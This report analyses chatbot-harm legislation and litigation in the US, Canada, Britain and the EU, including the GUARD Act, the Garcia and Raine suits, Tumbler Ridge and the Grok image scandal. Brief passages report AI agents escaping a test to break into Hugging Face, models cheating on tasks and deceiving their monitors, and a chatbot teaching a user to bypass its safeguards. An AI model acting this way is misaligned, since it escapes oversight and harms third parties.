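Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws and that White House officials disagreed about how many to override. It also reported that Cantwell saw no need to tie child safety to "bad AI policy". Blumenthal, whose own bill was the main thing offered in the deal, wanted to stop the White House from allying itself with large technology companies. Some free-market conservatives also disliked the terms. *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) describes the deal as trading free expression online for free markets.

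Senators also had other ways to pass child-safety legislation. Chuck Grassley and Richard Durbin, the leaders of the Judiciary Committee, proposed adding bills on explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to the annual defense bill. If that worked, senators could claim a success on child safety without conceding anything to the White House.

Two House members proposed a different bargain, aimed at people who worry about the most powerful models. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, developers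 with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines that risk much as SB 53 does, but its penalties could be heavier, at up to $1 million a day.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards. This would preempt any stricter rules a state legislature wanted to pass. The draft would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. State chatbot laws would mostly survive because they deal with how AI is used.

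| Proposal | Groups concerned with present harms | Groups concerned with catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's March draft | Gain a duty of care, chatbot rules and a right to sue | Gain possible federal inspection of advanced systems; state frontier laws in doubt |
| White House offer, June | Gain KOSA, protection of likenesses and age checks; could lose some state AI laws | Gain nothing; could lose state frontier laws |
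| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Keep most state chatbot laws; lose some rules on training data and watermarks | Gain a federal frontier law; lose state control over development for three years |
| KIDS Act | Gain a federal minimum without a duty of care | Gain and lose nothing |

Two of the best-known groups focused on catastrophic risk rejected the preemption clause in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, even though the draft addressed that risk. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" and praised state legislators for "fighting for families and communities". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", and pointed out that state laws already did far more for child safety.

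The White House asked children's advocates to accept federal protection at the expense of other people's state laws, a choice that Blackburn's defective compromise had not forced on them in 2025. In June 2026 many of them hesitated, and groups worried about catastrophe were turning down a deal weighted toward their own concerns. Loyalty to the alliance of 2025 may be part of the reason, but self-interest explains it just as well. By then both camps had won laws in the states and very little in Congress. A child-safety group that gave up state AI laws would risk chatbot rules it had just won, in exchange for a version of KOSA that the House had resisted for years.

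### The four tests

The GUARD Act is the federal bill most clearly linked to individual deaths. KOSA and the idea of preemption both predate the chatbot cases. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act soon after parents testified, and its ban on companions for minors resembles what Garcia had asked for, though she wanted to keep minors off chatbots altogether. Legislators had already applied age verification to pornography and social media. California's AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed two weeks before the senators introduced their bill, also offered a model for restricting minors' access to companions.

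The bill changed substantially, mostly in response to critics who thought it covered too many products. The final text has higher fines but regulates general chatbots much less. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licences for developers of advanced models in 2023, but they put nothing similar in this bill. The final text also limits regulations, so adding a licensing requirement later would require a new law.

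The bill's backers often cited the deaths. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* names Sewell, Adam and Juliana as the reason for the bill. Hawley told Fox News, "This isn't theoretical. This isn't about an esoteric problem." He was probably not comparing chatbots with any particular danger, but an argument based on harm already done to real children is hard to reuse for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

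*Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, reports that the number of sponsors grew from five senators in October to 12 in December. By May there were 20, of whom 13 were Democrats and seven Republicans. Supporters outside Congress ranged from The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, to the conservative American Principles Project. Cruz, who had led the Senate campaign for the moratorium, voted for the GUARD Act alongside Hawley and Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium. The bill leaves in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well, so all three could support it without settling their dispute over state powers.

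## Lawsuits by families and the growth of liability

Bereaved families have been suing AI companies since 2024 under laws much older than the GUARD Act, which would give them no right to sue. Every state lets people seek damages for dangerous products and careless conduct. These rules protect adults as well as children, which most of the new chatbot laws do only in part.

### What a family has to prove

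A complaint usually combines several claims, so that the case can continue if a judge rejects one of them. The details vary by state.

| Claim | What the family must prove | Main difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the harm; in many states, also that a safer design was feasible | The chatbot may not count as a product |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a danger that users would not recognise, and a proper warning would have prevented the harm | A lonely teenager might have ignored the warning |
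| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm | The company may have owed no duty to this person |
| Wrongful death | One of these wrongs caused the death, and the relatives suffered losses | The person had other reasons for despair |

Defective design claims appeal to families because they usually fall under strict liability, which can make a company pay even if it took reasonable care. But strict liability covers products, not services, and OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts have split on whether to treat social media as a product or a service. One California judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge asked whether each disputed feature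 was a product.

A family can still win its case if a court decides that the software is not a product. In 2023 a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but let young users sue for negligence, which meant the families would have to prove that the companies were careless. Two years later the judge sent three of those cases to juries, as Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*.

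Identifying a safer design could be harder. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses certain words over others. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a faulty line of code. The Raines instead challenge decisions that people at OpenAI made about the product. They allege that ChatGPT could already block users who asked for copyrighted material and that OpenAI chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, a safer design was available and OpenAI had already built most of it.

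### Causation, misuse and Section 230

The strongest defence in a suicide case is probably that the defendant did not cause the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to the defendant's conduct. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. OpenAI points to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts and says he also looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI service.

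OpenAI also blames Adam's death on his misuse of ChatGPT, as Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Its terms forbid using the product for self-harm. This argument is weaker because a manufacturer generally has to plan for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI itself estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, which makes such conversations look highly foreseeable. It published the estimate six months after Adam died, but his parents allege that its monitoring system had repeatedly flagged his messages while he was alive.

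Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally stops people from suing an online service over content that someone else provided. It has protected social networks from many claims about their users' posts. The law fits chatbots poorly because they compose their own replies, although a company might argue that a reply only reworks other people's text. Plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by suing over a product's features rather than users' posts, an approach the California judge in the social media cases accepted more than once.

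### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's suit produced the best-known ruling so far. Character.AI and Google asked the court to dismiss it, arguing mainly that the chatbot was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on their request on 21 May 2025 in *Order* (2025). At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

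Character.AI argued that its users' free speech rights included a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert this right for them, but it still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared the chatbot to characters in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that a resemblance wasn't enough. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and the player's choices, and the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together do the same. Conway was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

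Free-speech advocates thought this was badly wrong. FIRE, a civil liberties group, called the analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* that a "mountain" of precedent supported Character.AI, since courts had repeatedly thrown out suits blaming media companies for a young person's suicide. In 1988, for instance, a California court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne.

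The precedents are a serious problem for the families, but a song is the same for every listener, whereas the chatbot was responding to Sewell himself. Courts have treated messages to a particular vulnerable person differently. Massachusetts' highest court, for example, upheld a young woman's involuntary manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself. A later court could therefore decide that chatbot output is speech and still let some families sue.

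Conway also let the product claims continue. Lawyers describe this part of the ruling differently. National Law Review says the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The finding covered only claims about the app's design, not claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and nobody had yet tested the facts. Design and ideas are hard to separate in practice. In her complaint, Garcia objects both to the chatbots' humanlike mannerisms and to what they said to her son.

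The part of the order most relevant to frontier developers concerns Google, which had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied specialised computing that Character.AI could not have done without. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. Google could also be liable for aiding Character.AI, because Google's own researchers had allegedly warned that people would read too much into a model's words. A company that supplies a powerful model or the computing behind it might therefore be liable for what a smaller company builds, but only if it was closely involved, because Conway distinguished Google's tailored services from ones that anybody can buy.

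Conway refused to let the defendants appeal before trial, and the case ended with a settlement in January 2026. No appeals court ruled on the speech question, and no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death or whether Google shared the blame. Other judges may follow Conway's order but don't have to. The settlement spared Garcia years of litigation that she might have lost, but it left these questions as unsettled for other families as they had been in May 2025.

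### Raine and the cases that joined it

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. On 3 February 2026, a California judge ordered their case to proceed together with similar ones (Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). The coordinated litigation began with 12 suits and had about two dozen by July, when the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number could reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Nobody has yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product, or whether OpenAI owed the Raines' son Adam a duty and caused his death.

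Much of this litigation involves adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a motion that covered eight of the suits. Five involved deaths, and the dead were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. SB 1119, the California law named after Adam, would not have protected the three oldest. Four of the eight suits also claimed negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can serve as proof of carelessness. Every new rule on chatbots therefore gives future plaintiffs another standard to cite, even where the legislature gave them no right to sue under the rule itself.

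### Suits over violence against other people

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google over his adult son's death, alleging that its chatbot Gemini encouraged Jonathan to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. According to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, Google replied that Gemini had referred Jonathan to a crisis line several times and that "AI models are not perfect". OpenAI makes the same point about crisis referrals in the Raine case. Like ChatGPT, Gemini is a general assistant built on one of the most capable models, so the suit concerns a frontier developer's main product rather than a niche companion app.

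Other suits concern chatbot users who attacked other people. Families from Tumbler Ridge filed seven on 29 April, claiming that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the police (Michigan Public, 2026). In a Florida case about a university shooting, OpenAI answered that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The general rule favors OpenAI, because people normally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. In the best-known exception, the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist must take steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

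These cases matter more to the catastrophic-risk camp than the suicides do. If a developer must act when it sees a user planning a shooting, it would be hard to argue that it may ignore a user planning a biological attack. But a duty to report users also means companies read private conversations and send some to the police, which civil liberties groups in the present-harms camp would probably resist.

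Judges can act quickly when the danger is narrow enough. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco court to keep her ex-boyfriend, whom she accused of stalking her, off ChatGPT. Within days the judge ruled that his account would stay blocked and that OpenAI must hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The ruling kept in place a suspension that OpenAI had already agreed to.

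### What the companies changed

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards. It introduced parental controls within about five weeks. Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, two months after Garcia's suit, along with reminders after an hour of use. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar everyone under 18 from open-ended chats, which went well beyond what SB 243 required.

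The timing suggests that lawsuits had some effect, but Character.AI announced its ban the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would have required one. A company facing lawsuits, bills and bad press at once has no reason to say which of them led it to act. The changes also came long before any verdict. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that defendants may give in early because even those that would eventually win have to disclose internal tests and design decisions, and because unpredictable juries make settling attractive.

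On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing both high costs and possible liability from lawsuits. Disney agreed to buy some of its assets for $20 million. In early December the company announced that a bidder had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the buyer would not receive the data of users under 18.

The bankruptcy exposed a weakness of liability as a form of regulation. A bankruptcy filing generally halts lawsuits against a company, and injured people are then usually paid after secured lenders. Any family that had not settled would compete for what was left of a business once worth $1 billion. Conway's ruling on Google matters because Google, which had paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology, can afford to pay damages. Branch's proposal for compulsory insurance addresses the same problem for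 companies without a rich partner.

### Public enforcement moves toward frontier risk

Governments can sue without a bereaved family as the plaintiff. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry by ordering seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited children's use of them. It used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

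A year later the FTC was investigating possible violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC relied on its existing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it needed no AI statute. The administration, which opposed Utah's frontier bill, was thus using consumer law to ask some of the same questions about safety.

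On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, seven of them Republicans, filed coordinated suits against OpenAI that covered both harms to individuals and the risks of autonomous agents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines the suits. The main charge is that OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not, with examples including suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. In the same complaints, the states warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states also say that OpenAI did not deliver the larger share of computing power it had pledged to safety research.

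California went further a month later, on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

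The deception claim comes from consumer law. In the child-safety suits, a state compares what a company told parents with how its chatbot behaved. Bonta compares OpenAI's promises about security with models that allegedly "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and deceive the systems that monitor them. The state has to show that the statements were likely to mislead people, but not that anyone died or that a customer was injured. However, a company can protect itself from such a claim by promising less, without making anyone safer.

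The families' product claims fit the Hugging Face incident less well, because Hugging Face was not a customer hurt by something it had bought, and the agents escaped from a test that OpenAI was running. That may be why Bonta turned to public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, such as health and safety. California courts have accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought judges should leave such policy to legislators. OpenAI will probably make the same argument, which has some force because California's legislature considered dangerous models in 2025 and chose a law based mainly on disclosure.

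If Bonta wins, a judge could supervise how OpenAI tests its models and contains its agents. That would control frontier development more directly than SB 53 does, though none of the remedies Boone describes would limit computing power. The families' influence on the case is indirect. Bonta's office had been pressing OpenAI about safety since sending it a letter soon after the Raines sued, so it already knew the company well when the break-in happened. But the complaint concerns an event with no individual victim, and Bonta could have brought it even if no teenager had ever used ChatGPT.

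### Bills to widen or limit liability

Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, two weeks after the parents testified. The bill would define AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether they are products or services. People could then sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty or strict liability. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. Covered harms would include psychological damage and physical injury. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not use their terms of service to make users waive these rights, which would address the $100 cap the mother described to the Senate. States could keep stronger laws.

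The bill's main idea predates the publicized deaths. In 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed denying generative AI the protection of Section 230. The hearing gave the sponsors an occasion and witnesses, and they cited the families constantly. The bill has no compute threshold and no duty to assess catastrophic risks, but it defines an AI system broadly enough to cover a frontier model that helped someone carry out an attack, which gives it the widest reach of the proposals from the hearing. It appears not to have advanced, while the narrower GUARD Act passed committee unanimously.

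Other proposals would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would shield developers from many suits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their system, provided the developer publishes information about how the model works and where it fails. The rationale is that a trained professional can judge the output. That argument would not help a company in a suicide case like Adam Raine's, because he used ChatGPT without a professional to judge its answers.

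The White House's recommendations to Congress in March 2026 warned against open-ended liability and proposed that states should not penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a rule could end suits like those from Tumbler Ridge but not the Raines' suit.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported it. A developer could face a trial over one death but have a statutory defence if its model contributed to hundreds. Supporters of such bills argue that companies need clear standards and will follow them in return for protection. But under SB 3444, the safety reports would describe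 safeguards the company had chosen for itself.

### Whether both camps can support liability

Liability seems to be a common cause for groups focused on present harms and people who worry about catastrophe. The former want compensation for families and access to internal documents. The latter want companies to bear the cost of the risks they take, and courts can apply general principles to dangers that legislators haven't foreseen. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the chatbot cases could lead to mandatory testing for specific harms and break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". He conceded that such tests would be narrower than those many safety advocates want.

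But courts award damages after the harm has happened. Even a very rich company could not pay for a pandemic, and if an AI system escaped human control, there might be no working court. Because a company can lose only what it owns, it has too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost far more. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should be able to add punitive damages for the larger risk it ran. Legislators could also require strict liability and insurance.

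Weil's proposal depends on how closely the smaller harm resembles the larger one. A chatbot flattering a suicidal teenager is some evidence of rushed testing, but little evidence about whether the model could help build a weapon. A string of verdicts for bereaved parents might therefore make companies careful with teenagers without changing how they handle dangerous capabilities. The Hugging Face break-in fits the proposal much better, because agents that escape a test and attack another company have done on a small scale what people worried about catastrophic risk fear.

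Judging by the bills, the two camps have not yet made liability a shared priority. The right to sue was central to the fights over chatbot rules, but SB 53 and Utah's HB 286 left enforcement to the state attorney general. Their sponsors may have thought the bills would fail if they allowed private suits, and they were probably right about the industry's reaction. As a result, a family can sue under SB 243 over a chatbot's failure to follow a suicide protocol, while people injured in a disaster would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, with its uncertainties about duty and cause.

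The camps could also come to disagree about lawsuits. A group focused on catastrophe might accept a liability shield for AI developers in exchange for strict, independently audited safety standards, because it expects prevention to save more lives than compensation. Families would then lose the one form of pressure that doesn't depend on a legislature or a regulator. SB 3444 offered too little safety in return for many people to accept that trade, but a federal bill with real audits might divide the camps over liability, much as a carve-out for children could divide them over preemption.

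## Canada, Britain and the European Union

In the United States, families can sue a company before a jury, and states can legislate when Congress doesn't. Either fact might explain why publicized deaths there have led to lawsuits and chatbot rules but not to limits on powerful models. Canada, Britain and the European Union provide a rough test of these explanations, because their courts usually award bereaved families less and their governments divide power differently.

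### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself, according to police. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

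O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the events in a letter to Canadian ministers. An automated system detected the account, and employees then reviewed it to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to alert the police. They closed the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's test for a referral. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it found the suspect's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the first account.

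OpenAI therefore knew enough to ban the suspect and to consider calling the police. It is much less certain that a call would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited her home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there and later returned them, so a call from OpenAI would not have been their first warning.

Most of what she wrote to ChatGPT is still secret. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a Mother Jones journalist published some of her conversations in September and found that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards. In October, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI was contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

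### Canada's response

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, saying he was "deeply disturbed" that nobody had alerted the police in time (Global News, 2026). He and three other ministers met them on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, which the ministers had requested, and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. Solomon also met Sam Altman, and they reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic. Altman apologised to the town in April (CP24, 2026). OpenAI made all of these promises voluntarily.

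British Columbia wanted a legal duty, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in April that if the federal government did not act, the province would write its own rules for social media and chatbots, as Manitoba was doing (CFJC Today's *Feds need to bring in social media and AI protections for kids* (2026)).

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a summary by the law firm Torys, large chatbot services would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content or engage in harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour includes posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating users into an attachment that cuts them off from other people, and encouraging suicide or acts that could kill someone. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's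 worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

The bill also requires "emergency measures in crisis situations", but it doesn't set a rule on when a company must call the police. The Government of British Columbia (2026) welcomed the bill but complained that it lacked a "clear national reporting threshold" for threats of violence. To Do Canada, a consumer website, describes a weaker requirement that chatbot services disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis. Under that requirement, OpenAI could keep choosing its own threshold as long as it disclosed it. Regulations might still set a stricter rule. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, says the bill leaves dozens of key issues to them.

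Civil libertarians worry instead that companies will report too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions* argues that vague duties and heavy penalties will push companies to monitor conversations and give more of them to the police. Both complaints could prove right, because a company that fears a large fine might report thousands of harmless users and still miss the dangerous one.

C-34 regulates content and design but lacks a reporting duty. Several of its chatbot provisions fit the American suicides better than the shooting, where the main complaint was that employees had seen a warning and not reported it. Torys' summary does not mention training compute or tests for catastrophic risk.

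Canada has dealt with those subjects mainly through diplomacy. In November it joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate" but no common risk limits. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* opened by suggesting that anyone who wants to know how well voluntary standards work should "talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge". The shooting has become an argument for binding rules on AI companies in general, but it has not yet led to a bill on frontier models.

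### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Britain's best-known case involved social media rather than a chatbot. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017, and in January 2019 her father, Ian, told the BBC that he believed Instagram had helped kill her. That April, the government published a white paper proposing a duty of care for online services.

The inquest, a coroner's public inquiry into a death, ended in September 2022. Evidence showed that in her last six months Molly had saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, of which about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Executives from Meta and Pinterest had to answer questions in person. The coroner concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content", and that this content had contributed to her death more than minimally.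 Raine and Garcia have not obtained such a finding from an American court.

The Online Safety Bill was then before Parliament. Two months after the inquest, ministers dropped its duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults, which critics had called censorship. They also added a crime of encouraging serious self-harm. Bereaved families and their allies in the House of Lords later won a power for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain data about a dead child's online activity for a coroner. The act became law on 26 October 2023. Section 12 requires social networks and similar services to keep children away from the most harmful kinds of content, which section 61 defines to include content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. British law therefore covers a harm that most American chatbot bills leave out. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent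 of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Britain's chatbot gap and its missing frontier bill

Parliament designed the Online Safety Act for search engines and for services where people see one another's posts. In a November 2024 letter, Ofcom explained how the act applied to generative AI. The letter came after Sewell Setzer's death became public, and after Character.AI users had made chatbots that imitated Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, a murdered 16-year-old. Ofcom said the act covers sites where users share chatbots they have made, chatbots that search several websites, and tools that generate pornography. A chatbot that does none of this and only talks to one person is not covered. A long private conversation like Adam Raine's could fall outside the act, depending on which features the chatbot had.

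In January 2026 the scandal over sexualized images made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed the gap. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where people were posting the images, but said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating them. In February Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to make every chatbot provider comply with the act's duties on illegal content. Ministers then proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let them change the act by regulation.

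That plan would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain. It would do less about emotional dependence or extreme dieting advice, which are usually legal. In March, the government opened a separate consultation on protecting children online, including possible limits on their use of chatbots.

The frontier bill has moved far more slowly. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans, but didn't name a bill. When Starmer announced the chatbot change 19 months later, the government had still not published one. The idea had support in Parliament, where more than 100 members of the two houses had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Press reports attributed the delay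 partly to ministers' wish to stay close to the Trump administration. The bill had stalled a year before the Grok incident, so the chatbot rules didn't displace it.

### Grok and the AI Act

The images began spreading on X in late December 2025, when users found that Grok would undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. A few victims were well known, such as Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, but most were not. The scandal is therefore only partly an individual-harm incident, and officials responded more to its scale than to any single story.

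The European Commission, the EU's executive, ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The act already applied to X, so officials could act within weeks.

Changing the AI Act took longer. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. It proposed the delay because the technical standards weren't ready and companies complained about the cost. In March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amended the package to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their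 consent.

Negotiators agreed on the combined text on 7 May. It adds the ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, to the AI Act's prohibited practices and gives companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. It also moves the start of most high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Governments and industry already wanted this delay, so the Grok case didn't cause it. But the ban gave members of Parliament who disliked the delay something in the package to support.

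The act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025. The package did not postpone them or lower their compute threshold.

### The four tests

| | Canada: C-34 | Britain: Online Safety Act and chatbot plan | EU: ban on sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the proposal predate the incident? | Partly; a failed 2024 bill covered social media but not chatbots | Yes; ministers promised a law in 2018, and Ofcom had described the limits of its chatbot powers before Grok | The package did, but the ban did not |
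| Did the text change afterwards? | Chatbots are new since 2024; the committee takes up amendments in 2027 | Duties to children survived while those to adults shrank; the chatbot plan followed Grok | Yes, both chambers added the ban |
| Did backers cite the incident? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the change add a frontier safety rule? | No | No | No; the EU already had one |

In Canada, Marc Miller, the minister in charge of the Safe Social Media Act, cited Tumbler Ridge to the committee studying the bill, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). AI Governance and Safety Canada, which also campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the bill as "an important first step" in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). In that interview, its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, asked for chatbots that recognise distress and end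 dangerous conversations, but did not ask for a provision on frontier AI.

The sharper division was among people concerned with present harms. The bill would bar children under 16 from having accounts on social media platforms that have not won an exemption, which would require age checks. LeBrun (2026) reports in *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* that these measures were dividing the bill's supporters. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked the committee to rethink the age checks and make the new regulator more independent (Schuler, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*).

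British families have split over the same question. In January 2026, Ian Russell's foundation and the children's charity NSPCC opposed a blanket social media ban for under-16s, while Esther Ghey, Brianna's mother, supported one. In the EU, more than 100 civil society organisations had opposed the Digital Omnibus before the scandal. The package then came to include a ban that few of them would object to.

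### What differs from the United States

A publicized harm can evidently produce content rules without strong tort law. In England and Wales, a parent whose child dies through someone's negligence receives a fixed bereavement award, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. Few families would sue a technology company for that amount. The inquest into Molly Russell's death did much of what a lawsuit does in America, by revealing the posts she had seen and making executives explain them.

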